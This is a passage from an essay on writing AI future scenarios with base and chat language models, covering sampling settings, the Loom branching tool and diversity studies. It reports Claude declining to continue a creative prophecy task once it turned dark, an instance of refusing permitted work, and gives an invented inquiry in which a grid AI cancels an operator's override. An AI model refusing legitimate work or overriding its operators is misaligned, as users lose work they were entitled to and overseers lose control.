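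| Source | Different words used | Average length in characters | Unfinished scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 4,002 | 148 | – |
| GPT-3, four passes | 2,834 | 162 | 252 |
| GPT-3, six passes | 1,820 | 104 | 418 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,331 | 135 | 106 |
| GPT-4 | 2,261 | 128 | 31 |

Per 1,000 characters, the human set has about 25 different words and all four model sets have about 16. The GPT-3 version with four passes has the highest total of any model, but it also wrote the longest scenarios, and longer texts contain more different words. Dividing by length is a crude correction. New words become rarer as a text grows, so it favors the sets with shorter scenarios. The gap between people and models is still much better supported than any ranking of the models.

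The two GPT-3 versions also left many sentences unfinished, 23% after four passes and 39% after six. A planner would have to discard these, which reduces the usable variety. The six-pass version used fewer words overall, but its shorter scenarios could explain much of the drop. The drop is consistent with the later finding by Springer and colleagues that a closer fit to the tuning data goes with less varied stories.

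Kozachek then gave a random selection of the scenarios to 42 experts in foresight, AI and language technology, without saying where each one came from. The experts generally couldn't tell them apart. They rated the scenarios from GPT-3 with four passes as the most human-like and the real human scenarios as the least. So experts who read a few scenarios apparently didn't notice the difference in vocabulary that is clear across a thousand. An organisation that checks its AI-written scenarios one at a time could miss it too.

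The fine-tuned base model and the chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all failed to distinguish between 2030, 2040 and 2050, so choosing one kind of model over the other doesn't solve every problem with generated scenarios.

### The prophecies page and its continuation

Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, also assembled the prophecies page, a web page of quotations about language and thinking machines, arranged by date from Ovid in AD 8 to 2026. Many of the early quotations are real, such as I. J. Good's 1963 remarks about the first ultraintelligent machine, but many of the later ones are invented and attributed to real people.

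In *Is Claude a mystic?*, the blogger Jessica Taylor dates the start of the model-written material to 2024, but the boundary may be less clear. According to a note on the page, some quotations are apocryphal, and an entry for 2020 is attributed to the novelist Anthony Burgess, who died in 1993.

It is also hard to establish which model wrote the entries. Pressman's *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* includes a review that links the passages about an AI called Mu to code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, with Janus selecting the output. Those passages match the page's entries for 2026. But Claude Opus 4 wrote the review, and a chat model's account of where a text came from is weak evidence.

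The entries for 2025 and 2026 take many forms. In one, a browser plug-in explains the hidden motives of soap-opera characters until it starts to explain its own explanations. In another, supposedly from a newspaper, AI leaders and Chinese officials agree to stop producing AI weapons. A diary writer no longer fears deep learning. Near the end, the large technology companies vanish and their web addresses lead to pages that read "Hold Still".

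Few people would get this from a chat model by asking for a scenario about 2026. The entries vary less in theme than in form. They often return to mirrors, recursion and texts that write themselves, perhaps because the older quotations at the top of the page are about these subjects.

Human selection may explain some of the strangeness. In *language ex machina*, Janus describes how code-davinci-002 wrote a different text, an essay, from a single heading. Janus chose among continuations with Loom, an interface for branching texts, and made occasional small edits. If the prophecies were produced similarly, they reflect Janus's taste as well as the model's probabilities.

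This effect can be strong. Suppose one continuation in eight is dark, and someone reads eight continuations at each step and keeps a dark one whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of the eight is dark is 1 − (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or 66%, so about two-thirds of the steps in the finished text will be dark. A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell that just one in eight of the original continuations was dark.

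Taylor later tried the page on a chat model, Claude Opus. Taylor gave it the quotations up to 2022 and asked for more, starting from 2023, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Taylor published the entire run with a commentary.

The early entries describe AI as a reflection of human writing, and in one of them Claude speaks as itself. In later entries, humans merge with a collective machine mind, and a resistance movement ends up serving what it opposes. An informational parasite called the Basilisk then infects minds that span galaxies. Soon afterwards, Claude declined to write more, noting that the prophecies had taken a dark turn. Taylor thought tuning might be the reason.

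In this run, a chat model wrote dozens of bleak and peculiar futures when its task was to extend a collection of quotations, though it would probably have answered a plain request with a balanced overview. Tuning had not removed the ability to write such futures, at least in this model. Some of the blandness people attribute to chat models may therefore come from how the models are prompted. The refusal suggests that the assistant's habits were still present and could return partway through a document.

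Framing isn't the only possible explanation for what Claude wrote. In *Is Claude a mystic?*, Taylor had asked Claude Opus to run a text adventure called "Banana Quest". Spiritual themes appeared consistently by about the fiftieth message, with talk of a "cosmic dance of creation and destruction". *Claude Finds God*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, describes a similar drift in later Claude models. When two copies talk without a set topic, the conversation turns spiritual by default, especially with Opus.

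The interview discusses Scott Alexander's explanation that a slight inclination grows as each copy reflects it back to the other. Something similar could happen in a long run with one model, because each new prophecy becomes part of the prompt for the next. The themes of ego death and the void may therefore come more from Claude's own tendencies than from the idea of a prophecy. If so, they would be a product of the model's training, and possibly of its tuning, rather than something tuning had hidden.

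The two texts are also a poor basis for comparing base and chat models. The models came from different companies and had different training. Janus seems to have chosen among many outputs, while Taylor published one run in full. Even with everything else equal, a single run can't show how often a model writes a given future. Another run from the same prompt might have ended in a utopia, or stopped at the second request.

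### A matched test

Nobody appears to have published a large comparison of AI futures written by a base model and a chat model of the same family. The experiment wouldn't be hard to design, and most of its parts already exist in research on general fiction.

The researcher would start with a model family whose training stages are public, such as Olmo 3, and write perhaps 50 openings to give to every model. These should include newspaper pages, diaries, policy reports and novels, and only some should hint at trouble.

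When Li and colleagues compared the base and SFT versions, the prompt format changed along with the model, so the effect of the format needs to be examined separately. A better design would ask each model both to continue a page and to answer a plain request for a scenario. For the base model, the request could appear as an assignment at the top of an essay. The invented percentages below show how often stories might end badly under two explanations.

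| Model | Continues a page | Answers a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 25% |
| Chat model, if tuning is the main cause | 6% | 5% |
| Chat model, if the prompt is the main cause | 28% | 5% |

An experiment with only the right-hand column couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Many informal comparisons are even worse, because they compare a base model continuing a page with a chat model answering a request.

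Smaller differences between models take more stories to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad endings from 25% to 10%, a researcher needs about 100 independent stories per model. A fall from 25% to 20% requires about 1,100 per model. Stories from the same opening tend to resemble each other, so adding openings helps more than adding continuations of the same one. If a model writes a particular future 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 stories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

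Each model should write at several temperatures, including 1, to show whether the result depends on the setting. It should also continue until the story ends. *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games* (2023) used this approach with game stories and sorted them by whether their endings were positive, negative or neutral.

Three labels are probably too few for AI futures. A story in which a government bans AI after an accident could be positive or negative, depending on the reader. Coders could instead record who holds power at the end, how many people were harmed and whether the main problem remains. They should judge tone separately, because a calm report can describe a disaster.

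Coders shouldn't know which model wrote a text, but this will be difficult to hide. They can recognize a chat model by its bold headings and tidy endings, or a base model by a sudden subscription notice. Removing the formatting would help a little. The researcher could also ask coders to guess the source, then check whether their guesses affected their judgments.

At least two people should code each text, so that the researcher can measure their agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

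$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of texts on which the coders agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of endings and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.67. For comparison, the emotion classifier that Li and colleagues used reached 0.68 against human labels, and endings may be harder to agree on than emotions.

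Refusals and unusable texts should have their own categories. If a chat model refuses mainly when a story turns dark, as Claude did, dropping the refusals will make its futures look more cheerful than the full record would. The researcher should also ask people to finish the same openings, because comparing only the two models can't show whether the base model is too dark or the chat model too mild.

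Generating the stories would be cheap, since Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for their 20,000, but reading them would take a lot of time. With 50 openings, 25 continuations of each, two models and two tasks, there would be 5,000 texts. If two coders each spent three minutes on every text, they would need 500 hours in total.

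## Using a base model to write AI futures

People who use base models for AI futures write the start of a document, have the model generate several continuations, keep one and repeat from there. This takes much longer than asking a chat model for a scenario, and most of the output goes unused.

### Setting up the document

The type of document affects which futures a base model is likely to write. An official inquiry exists only if something went wrong and a government survived to investigate it, so it rules out both extinction and an uneventful decade. A memoir implies that its author survived, and a history textbook implies that schools still exist. A news report has fewer limits of this kind, because its writer doesn't yet know how events will end. Anyone who wants a broad set of futures should therefore use several types of document, since even a thousand continuations of one inquiry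 are unlikely to include a future without a government.

The heading and date come next. A future date alone suggests fiction, so the heading should include the dull details of a real document, such as a volume number. It also helps to start partway through the report, at a chapter heading, so that the model gets to events sooner. Real reports open with contents lists and terms of reference, and a model given page one will probably write those first.

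The writer may also have to supply recent history. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's documentation for a model released in 2026, lists a pretraining data cutoff of January 2025. If a scenario depends on a 2026 event, the document has to mention it.

If the model keeps getting the format wrong, the writer can put two or three short examples above the opening, such as summaries of earlier inquiries. The model will probably copy their content as well as their layout. If they all blame staff who ignored warnings, the new inquiry is likely to do the same, so it's better to choose examples that give different causes.

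The writer then samples many continuations at settings that allow fairly varied output. Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 for Gemma 4, which is a reasonable place to start. To find out how often a model writes a given future, the writer should draw complete continuations from the opening and include every one in the count. A writer who wants one good scenario can instead sample a paragraph at a time, branch from the promising ones and save the rest.

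### An inquiry dated 2038

Here is an invented example, with none of the text taken from a model. The scenario concerns an AI system that runs an electricity network, and the prompt begins with this heading:

> THE KELDER INQUIRY
> Report on the loss of operator control of the northern electricity network, 11–13 January 2037
> Laid before Parliament 14 June 2038
> Volume 1, Chapter 4: The first night

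The writer could follow it with any of three openings. What each would attract is a guess, based on the kinds of document in which such sentences usually appear. The first is a log of events:

> 4.1 At 23:52 the dispatch system cut supply to Kelder and Stott for the third time that evening. The duty engineer, Mr Farrow, entered the manual override. The system accepted the override and cancelled it eleven seconds later.

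Clock times and numbered paragraphs are common in accident reports, so this prompt should lead the model to write about control-room records, equipment names and a technical cause. The last sentence could lead it to write a thriller instead, because a machine cancelling a human command is a stock scene in that genre. "The override had no effect" would be safer, but it removes a detail that some writers would want to explore.

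The second opening is about the organisation:

> 4.1 Thirty-one witnesses told us they had known before January 2037 that the override did not work. Most had assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

This opening resembles those of inquiries into hospitals and government departments. Likely continuations include unanswered memos, a badly written contract and a regulator with too few staff. A planner might find these the most useful, since an organisation can act on these causes. But because the opening already places the blame on people, few continuations will cover the possibility that the system was pursuing a goal of its own.

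The third begins with a member of the public:

> 4.1 Mrs Sallow told us that the heating came back at about four, and that the voice on the helpline apologised to her by name, although she had not given it.

Real inquiries quote witnesses too, so the chapter may go on to describe cold houses and a death on the second night. But the last sentence could also come from a ghost story, and some continuations will probably become one. Others may report more of the call, and a newer base model could make the helpline sound like a chatbot.

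Twenty continuations of each opening would give a rough test of these guesses. The writer could also try a less definite opening, such as "We have not been able to agree on why the override failed."

### How Loom works

In most writing tools based on language models, the user sees one text at a time. The essayist Gwern points out in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* that generated text is a tree of possible continuations, with all but one branch hidden. Loom displays the tree. Each node contains a passage, and the nodes below it contain different continuations of that passage. The user can go back to any node and generate more continuations.

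Reynolds and McDonell, who described an early version in 2021, gave it two main views. One shows the branches as a diagram, and the other shows a single branch from beginning to end as ordinary text. Users can bookmark passages, search the tree and keep notes outside it. They can also join branches, for example so that a software fault and an attack lead to the same blackout. A model won't join branches by itself, because it only adds text to the end of one branch.

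Reynolds and McDonell also proposed a way to choose branch points automatically. The program draws different next tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a point where one token has a probability of 0.99 nearly always gets a single branch. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, the point gets at least three branches.

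Later tools work similarly. In the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a note-taking program, pressing Ctrl+Space generates a chosen number of continuations from the cursor. *First Cloth* (2026) shows a small tree from a newer tool called coloom. A person wrote "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and GPT-4's base model generated two branches. Even the most likely next word, "working", had a probability of only about 15% (a log probability of −1.88).

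The fullest account of regular use comes from Janus, in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, a proposal for using base models to extend human thinking in AI safety research. Janus usually generates fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes more than a hundred, and rarely goes more than a paragraph before branching again. Janus types little, often half a sentence or a single word, and steers the text mostly by choosing among continuations. The largest tree of continuations produced this way has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300. Janus has used the method to explore futures shaped by increasingly powerful generative AI, among other subjects.

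Reynolds and McDonell found, however, that when generating text took less effort than editing it, users became passive and accepted whatever structure the model produced. They thought this was fine for exploring alternatives quickly but bad for writing, and they added features to encourage editing.

### The case for base models, and the complaints

Nous Research, a company that releases open models, makes the most sweeping case for base models in its essay *The Instruct Monomyth*. The essay describes tuning as censorship that prunes the realities a model could otherwise simulate, and it calls for base models along with "good steering, and good search". Steering and search matter because a wide range is of little use to someone who can't find the good parts. The essay is closer to a manifesto than an argument and includes no measurements. It also praises Hermes, Nous Research's own line of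 instruction-tuned models, so Nous Research doesn't reject all tuning.

Gwern's argument is easier to test. *Generative AI mode collapse* explains that companies accept the loss of variety because tuning improves the first answer a casual user sees, while the sameness shows only across many answers, as it did in Kozachek's experiment.

In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern rightly adds that a chat model's dull story sets only a lower bound on what the underlying model can write. But Gwern then concludes that the underlying model must be much better, which doesn't follow, because a lower bound doesn't show how much better the model can write. People have to read what base models write to find that out. West and Potts's poetry contest suggests that base models do produce good writing, but that it takes some effort to find.

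*Cyborgism* points out that a company whose users read only the first answer has to improve the worst outputs. Variation helps people who read many outputs and keep the best, as long as the reading is worth their time.

In 2023, a hobbyist who wrote stories and game characters was tired of chat models' clichés and happy endings, and tried the base version of Llama 2 70B. It kept repeating the same sentence or structure, and the hobbyist thought it was worse than the chat models. Another user replied that a chat model will at least write something dystopian when told to. This narrows the advantage of base models to writing futures that nobody would have thought to request.

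Even enthusiasts report mixed results. Three of Reynolds and McDonell's five test users described a new sense of creative freedom, but they were using the researchers' own tool. Janus wrote in 2023 that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and that its main benefit had been a better understanding of language models.

### What goes wrong

Loops are probably the most obvious failure. If two paragraphs of the inquiry begin "The operators were not informed", a third is more likely to, and each repeat makes the next more likely. Numbered findings are especially prone to this because real ones are repetitive. A low temperature makes it worse, because the most likely token is often the repeated one. The writer usually has to delete everything from the start of the pattern onward, because deleting only the last repeat leaves the others in the prompt.

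Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the report gives two different dates for the blackout, it reads more like the work of a careless author, and the base model becomes more likely to add further errors.

A continuation can also drift into another genre. Janus's first historical simulations with GPT-3 soon slid into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. Janus kept the historical figures recognisable by retrying, cutting short or editing any passage that spoiled them. In the Kelder inquiry, the writer could stop the continuation at the first sentence that doesn't belong in an official report. But cutting every surprise will make the inquiry very conventional, so it makes sense to keep an odd event if the document still describes it in an official style.

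Models often lose track of earlier events in long texts. A model can use only the text that fits in its context window. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* gives TrueBase's window as 8,192 tokens, which is very roughly 6,000 English words. Once the report is longer than that, Mr Farrow's override on the first night may no longer be in the window. Gemma 4 31B has a window of up to 256,000 tokens, but a model can still fail to use text that fits.

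Reynolds and McDonell's users had less trouble with this than one might expect, even with GPT-3's short context window. The current page often implies the main past events, and users could discard branches that contradicted them. For exact facts, the writer can insert a chronology and update it as the story grows. Inquiry reports often include one, so it won't look out of place.

Memorised passages are the hardest failure to notice, because they tend to be well written. A base model can reproduce text from its training data, especially text that appeared there many times. Copying standard wording about terms of reference does little harm. It's more serious if the model copies the causes of a real blackout and changes the names, because a reader may then mistake an account of the past for an original idea about the future. The writer should search the web for distinctive sentences and compare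 the plot with well-known accidents. Someone who knows the field should also read the scenario, because a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase.

### Choosing branches and reporting them

The person steering a base model also biases what it writes. Janus says that as the simulations improved, the generated text was increasingly about the machine producing it. In one story, a character interrupted a fight to describe a "Loom of Time". Janus steered another character towards asking about it, and a later branch produced an operating manual for such a device. Janus then built Loom. Janus says this couldn't have happened without the many small choices that brought the story into line with Janus's own thinking. Someone else using the same model might have steered the story back to the fight.

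The bias can also compound, because each chosen passage becomes part of the next prompt. After three grim paragraphs, the model is more likely to write a fourth. Even if the user then chooses at random, the story will probably stay darker than one nobody had steered.

A record of what the writer discarded lets readers judge how much a story reflects the writer's taste rather than the model's tendencies. Suppose the writer of the Kelder inquiry draws 24 continuations of the opening and 8 at each of 14 later branch points, and keeps 15 of the resulting 136 passages. The record might show that 19 of the other 121 looped, 22 changed genre, 3 copied existing text and 77 were usable. The 77 usable passages matter most. If the operators regain control by morning in 60 of them but never do in the published version, the published ending reflects the writer's taste more than the model's tendencies.

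Gwern offers a rough way to measure how much a person has contributed. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, which is mainly about images, picking the best of four adds at most two bits of information, because log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. The choices in the Kelder example add at most

$$\log_2 24 + 14 \times \log_2 8 \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

Gwern estimates that an image prompt carries perhaps half a bit of information per character, or less. At half a bit, 47 bits would fill a prompt of about 93 characters, which seems surprisingly little for 15 choices. But the measure doesn't show what each choice decided, which may be whether anyone ever regains control of the network or only the name of a witness.

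Anyone who publishes a scenario written with a base model should give the exact model, the settings, the full prompt and any text typed in along the way. They should also report how many passages they sampled and kept at each branch point, and why they discarded the rest. Loom makes this fairly easy because its public code, socketteer's *loom*, can save a whole tree to a file.

It would also help to print a few complete, unselected continuations generated afresh from the opening. A random sample from the tree would still be biased, because the tree has the most branches where the writer was most interested. A stricter writer could decide in advance to discard only passages that loop, leave the document or copy existing text, and then choose randomly among the rest.

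### Which base models people can use in late 2026

Several capable base models are available to download. The table lists recent ones.

| Base model | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | April 2026 | 292 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | February 2026 | 35 billion |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | January 2026 | 398 billion |
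| Mistral Large 3.0 Base | December 2025 | – |
| Kimi K2 Base | July 2025 | 1 trillion |

DeepSeek offers the largest of these, followed by Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*. Both need a powerful server. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 31B as suitable for workstations, so it is more practical for most people. Mistral still lists its base model as active.

These models differ in how much chat material they were trained on. Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its base model on the markers that separate turns in a chat, and says the model isn't meant for "direct interaction". TrueBase was trained without instruction data, which Arcee AI notes is included in most other base releases. So TrueBase may be better for someone who wants to avoid assistant prose, despite its short context window.

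People without suitable hardware can use a hosting service. Featherless' *Qwen3.5-9B-Base* (2026), for example, offers a small base model with a 32,000-token context window. The service must accept plain text, because wrapping the prompt in a chat template would give the base model a conversation to continue instead of an inquiry.

Some of the newest open models seem to be available only as tuned models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built for agent work and mentions no base version. Mistral presents Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, as a single model for following instructions and reasoning. Someone who prefers base models may therefore have to use an older generation.

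The leading American companies offer less access to base models. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced two replacements for its GPT-3 base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI said it had no plans to publicly release more models through its interface for continuing plain text. Its *Deprecations* later set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both replacements. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so they are presumably no longer available.

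According to a 2023 comment on *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working with base models, OpenAI also gave a limited group of researchers access to GPT-4's base model. The coloom example shows that at least one person still had access in June 2026. Anthropic appears to have released no base model. Google releases base versions of Gemma but not of Gemini, its main commercial model. Writers who want to use these companies' strongest models therefore have to work with chat models.

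## Getting a wider range from a chat model: decoding, prompts and help from its base model

People who can't run a base model, or don't want to sort through its output, can try to get more varied AI futures from a chat model. They can make its decoding more random, change the prompt, or use its base model to generate some of the words. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on short stories, poems and lists of ideas, and disagree about how well several of them work.

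### Raising the temperature

In the earlier example of three endings, after preference tuning about 1% of stories ended in catastrophe, 17% ended in muddling through and 82% ended hopefully. Suppose a user could apply a temperature of 2 to whole stories. That means taking the square root of each share and rescaling the results to add up to one, which gives about 8%, 29% and 64%. Catastrophe becomes much more common but remains well below its 25% share before tuning.

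Bringing the share of catastrophic endings back to 25% would take a temperature above 8. Even then, hopeful endings would be the most common, whereas muddling through was the most common before tuning. Raising the temperature makes the shares more equal, so it doesn't restore the original shares, which were unequal.

Real decoders also work token by token, so a higher temperature makes every word choice more random, including the many that don't affect the plot. Suppose that at one point in a sentence only one word is right, and 50,000 junk tokens split a total probability of 0.01% equally. With no top-p or similar filter, the junk tokens' combined share rises to about 7% at a temperature of 1.5 and about 69% at 2, so the story would turn to nonsense long before it reached a different ending.

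*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a moderate increase in temperature can add little variety. The study collected 990 ideas from a chat model at each temperature and sorted them into categories. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the number of categories from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to sort. The study also tested gpt-5.6-sol, a newer reasoning model that has no temperature setting.

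Models differ in how high a temperature they can tolerate. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open chat models on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven. The six mostly failed by rambling until they hit the length limit or by never stating an answer.

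Tuning also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which was tuned differently from the same base, lost 19. Accuracy is not the same as variety, but anyone who plans to write scenarios at a temperature of 1.3 should first check that the model stays coherent there.

### Min-p and the dispute over it

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed keeping only the tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the likeliest token's:

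$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

Here *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely token. The user sets *p*<sub>base</sub>, usually to 0.05 or 0.1; despite its name, it has nothing to do with base models. The cut-off rises and falls with *p*<sub>max</sub>, so it removes most alternatives when one token is very likely and keeps more when many are plausible.

In one example from the min-p paper, the model must choose the next word in a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 that falls to 34.4%, and top-p raises it only to 38.2%, so the model would usually write another word. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%. It keeps more candidate words in a fantasy story about a battle, where the next word is much less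 certain.

Nguyen and colleagues reported large benefits from min-p at high temperatures. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, Mistral 7B at temperature 2 scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p. Guessing would score 25%, so the gap mainly shows that the model could still give a readable answer with min-p. At temperature 1, the two methods were less than a point apart.

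They also reported that people preferred text written with min-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed those ratings and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the total. With these included, min-p was significantly better in only one of twelve comparisons after a correction for the number of tests.

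Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second rating study. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in that study, min-p beat the other methods only at high temperatures, where its stories scored lower for quality and diversity than at milder settings. A user who wanted the best stories would have chosen the milder settings, where min-p had no clear advantage.

La Rosa's results help explain the disagreement. At a temperature of 1.3, min-p and similar filters recovered most of the accuracy that the fragile models had lost. In models that stayed accurate, none of the filters improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Min-p therefore seems to prevent a real failure, but users can also avoid that failure by keeping the temperature down.

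Long scenarios are a harder test, because one bad stretch can spoil everything after it. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), most sampling filters had failed by temperature 2, but min-p at 0.2 or higher still worked. Six recent models also failed at the lower temperature of 1, falling into loops in 56% to 81% of long texts.

A filter that strict can remove the futures a user is looking for. Suppose a single token decides between the three endings, and the temperature of 2 has raised catastrophe to 8% and lowered the hopeful ending to 64%. With *p*<sub>base</sub> at 0.1, the cut-off is 6.4% and catastrophe stays in, but at 0.2 the cut-off is about 13% and the filter removes it.

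The order of the steps also matters. Some software, including the popular program llama.cpp, filters before it applies the temperature. Even the looser setting would then remove catastrophe, because its probability would still be about 1% when the filter runs.

### Asking for something different

A large comparison of stories suggests that changing the sampling settings or simply asking for variety does little to widen a chat model's range. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. For each prompt, it used two stories by people and two by each of ten chat models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and versions of Olmo 3 7B from three stages of its tuning.

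They then showed a judge three stories written for the same prompt and asked which of the first two had a plot closer to the third's. Two groups of human annotators agreed on 86% of a sample of 100 sets. For the full comparison of 53,240 sets, the researchers used software that broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes and compared those. The software agreed with the annotators 82% of the time.

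To measure self-similarity, they show the judge a story by one writer, along with a second story by the same writer and one by somebody else. Self-similarity is how often the judge picks the same writer's story as the closer match, so 50% would mean no particular resemblance.

For most of the larger models it was between 80% and 90%, with Kimi K2.5 lower at 73.9%. For people it was 30.8%, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write something like an average of human plots, which is fairly close to each individual story but leaves out the differences between them.

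The human figure, however, compares stories by two different people, while each model's figure compares stories by the same model. A person writing twice from the same prompt might also repeat a plot. But that can't explain why different models' stories were so similar. When the reference story came from a model, the judge picked a human candidate over a model's in only 9% to 17% of cases.

D K and Hatzel tried to restore variety by adjusting temperature and top-p for the three Olmo stages, using a small trained model as the judge. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of the SFT version from 99.2% to 76.9%, but it made little difference after preference tuning. Top-p had no consistent effect at any stage. They didn't test temperatures above 1, so this shows only that ordinary settings don't bring the variety back.

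In the other remedy, models took turns writing stories. Each one saw all the earlier stories for that prompt, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories were still much closer to each other than to people's. A planner who keeps asking a chat model for "a completely different scenario" may likewise get a familiar plot in a new setting.

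The study can't show how much of the sameness comes from tuning, because D K and Hatzel left out Olmo's base model after it failed to write coherent stories or keep to the word limit in early trials. The prompt may explain some of that failure, since base models don't reliably follow instructions about length.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) provides a ready-made prompt that asks for five responses, drawn either from the full range or only from those with a probability below 0.10. For example, a user might ask for five one-paragraph scenarios about AI in 2041, each with a probability below 0.10.

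The method comes with a theory of why tuning narrows writing. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters like familiar text, so part of the reward for an answer *y* depends on how likely the base model was to write it:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \text{base}(y)$$

The number α measures how strongly raters favour typical text. They checked this on 6,874 pairs of answers that had equal ratings for correctness, and found that raters did tend to score the more typical answer as more helpful. Putting this reward into the preference-tuning formula gives

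$$\text{tuned}(y) \propto \text{base}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \times \exp(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta)$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor makes no difference, and tuning just makes likely answers more likely. In the example of the three endings, with original shares of 25%, 45% and 30%, the exponent is 2 if α equals β, and the shares become about 18%, 57% and 25%. Muddling through, the most typical ending, gains at the expense of the other two.

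Applying a temperature of 2 to whole stories would undo this exactly, but it couldn't undo the effect in the earlier version of the example, where raters liked hopeful endings for their own sake. So whether looser decoding could work even in principle depends on what raters were rewarding, and in real tuning they probably reward both familiarity and hope.

Zhang and colleagues think that asking for a distribution helps because the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three in a row in which a woman called Elara vanishes from a shared home. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

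Human raters saw smaller differences. They scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. For stories, asking for a plain list made almost no difference, and the gain came from the probabilities.

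In a test on poems, Tülu 3 70B after DPO kept 24% of its base model's diversity with direct requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. Changing only the prompt thus recovered much of the lost diversity, though the poems may not be the same ones the base model would write.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, supports the simpler part of the method, which is asking for several answers together. It compared prompts that asked for different numbers of answers at a time, and found that asking for all of them in a single prompt gave the most varied set. The case for adding probabilities is weaker for now, because it rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

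Liu and colleagues also found that no single model gave the most varied set of good answers to every prompt. On questions from real users, the best single model reached 23.8% of the maximum score, and picking the best model for each question would have raised that to 33.0%. Trying a second model may therefore help as much as rewording the request.

A probability of 0.08 beside a scenario is the model's estimate of how often it would give that answer, not the chance that the scenario will happen. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Even if that accuracy carried over to scenarios, the numbers would reflect how often people write about each future, so a popular subject such as killer robots could get a high number even if it were unlikely.

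When a chat model writes five scenarios in one reply, each tends to be short. A user can ask for sketches first and then have the model develop each one in a new conversation. Each sketch should include the ending, because the model may otherwise add a hopeful one.

### Changing what the prompt assumes

A user can also get more variety by giving the model different starting points. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios* (title shortened), a 2025 study of portfolio risk, is the closest test of this on scenarios, though it covers economic shocks. Language models wrote figures for growth, inflation and interest rates in seven countries. With a GPT model, scenarios for different countries from the same prompt were about 1.6 units apart on average, while scenarios for the same country from different prompts were 2.9 to 3.7 units apart.

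Changing the prompt changed the scenarios about twice as much as changing the country did. For AI futures, this suggests writing one prompt in which a software fault causes the crisis, another in which a government does, and so on, instead of sampling one general prompt many times. But users have to think of the causes themselves, so they won't get any they hadn't already considered.

*Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by having the model invent personas and answer as each of them, with a filtered form of temperature scaling. It reports that this makes answers less alike, and presents the result as a reply to earlier claims that neither prompts nor sampling could do so. Its tests don't cover AI futures. The invented personas may also lean towards helpful experts, who might agree about 2041 more than real people would.

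### Mixing the two models' probabilities

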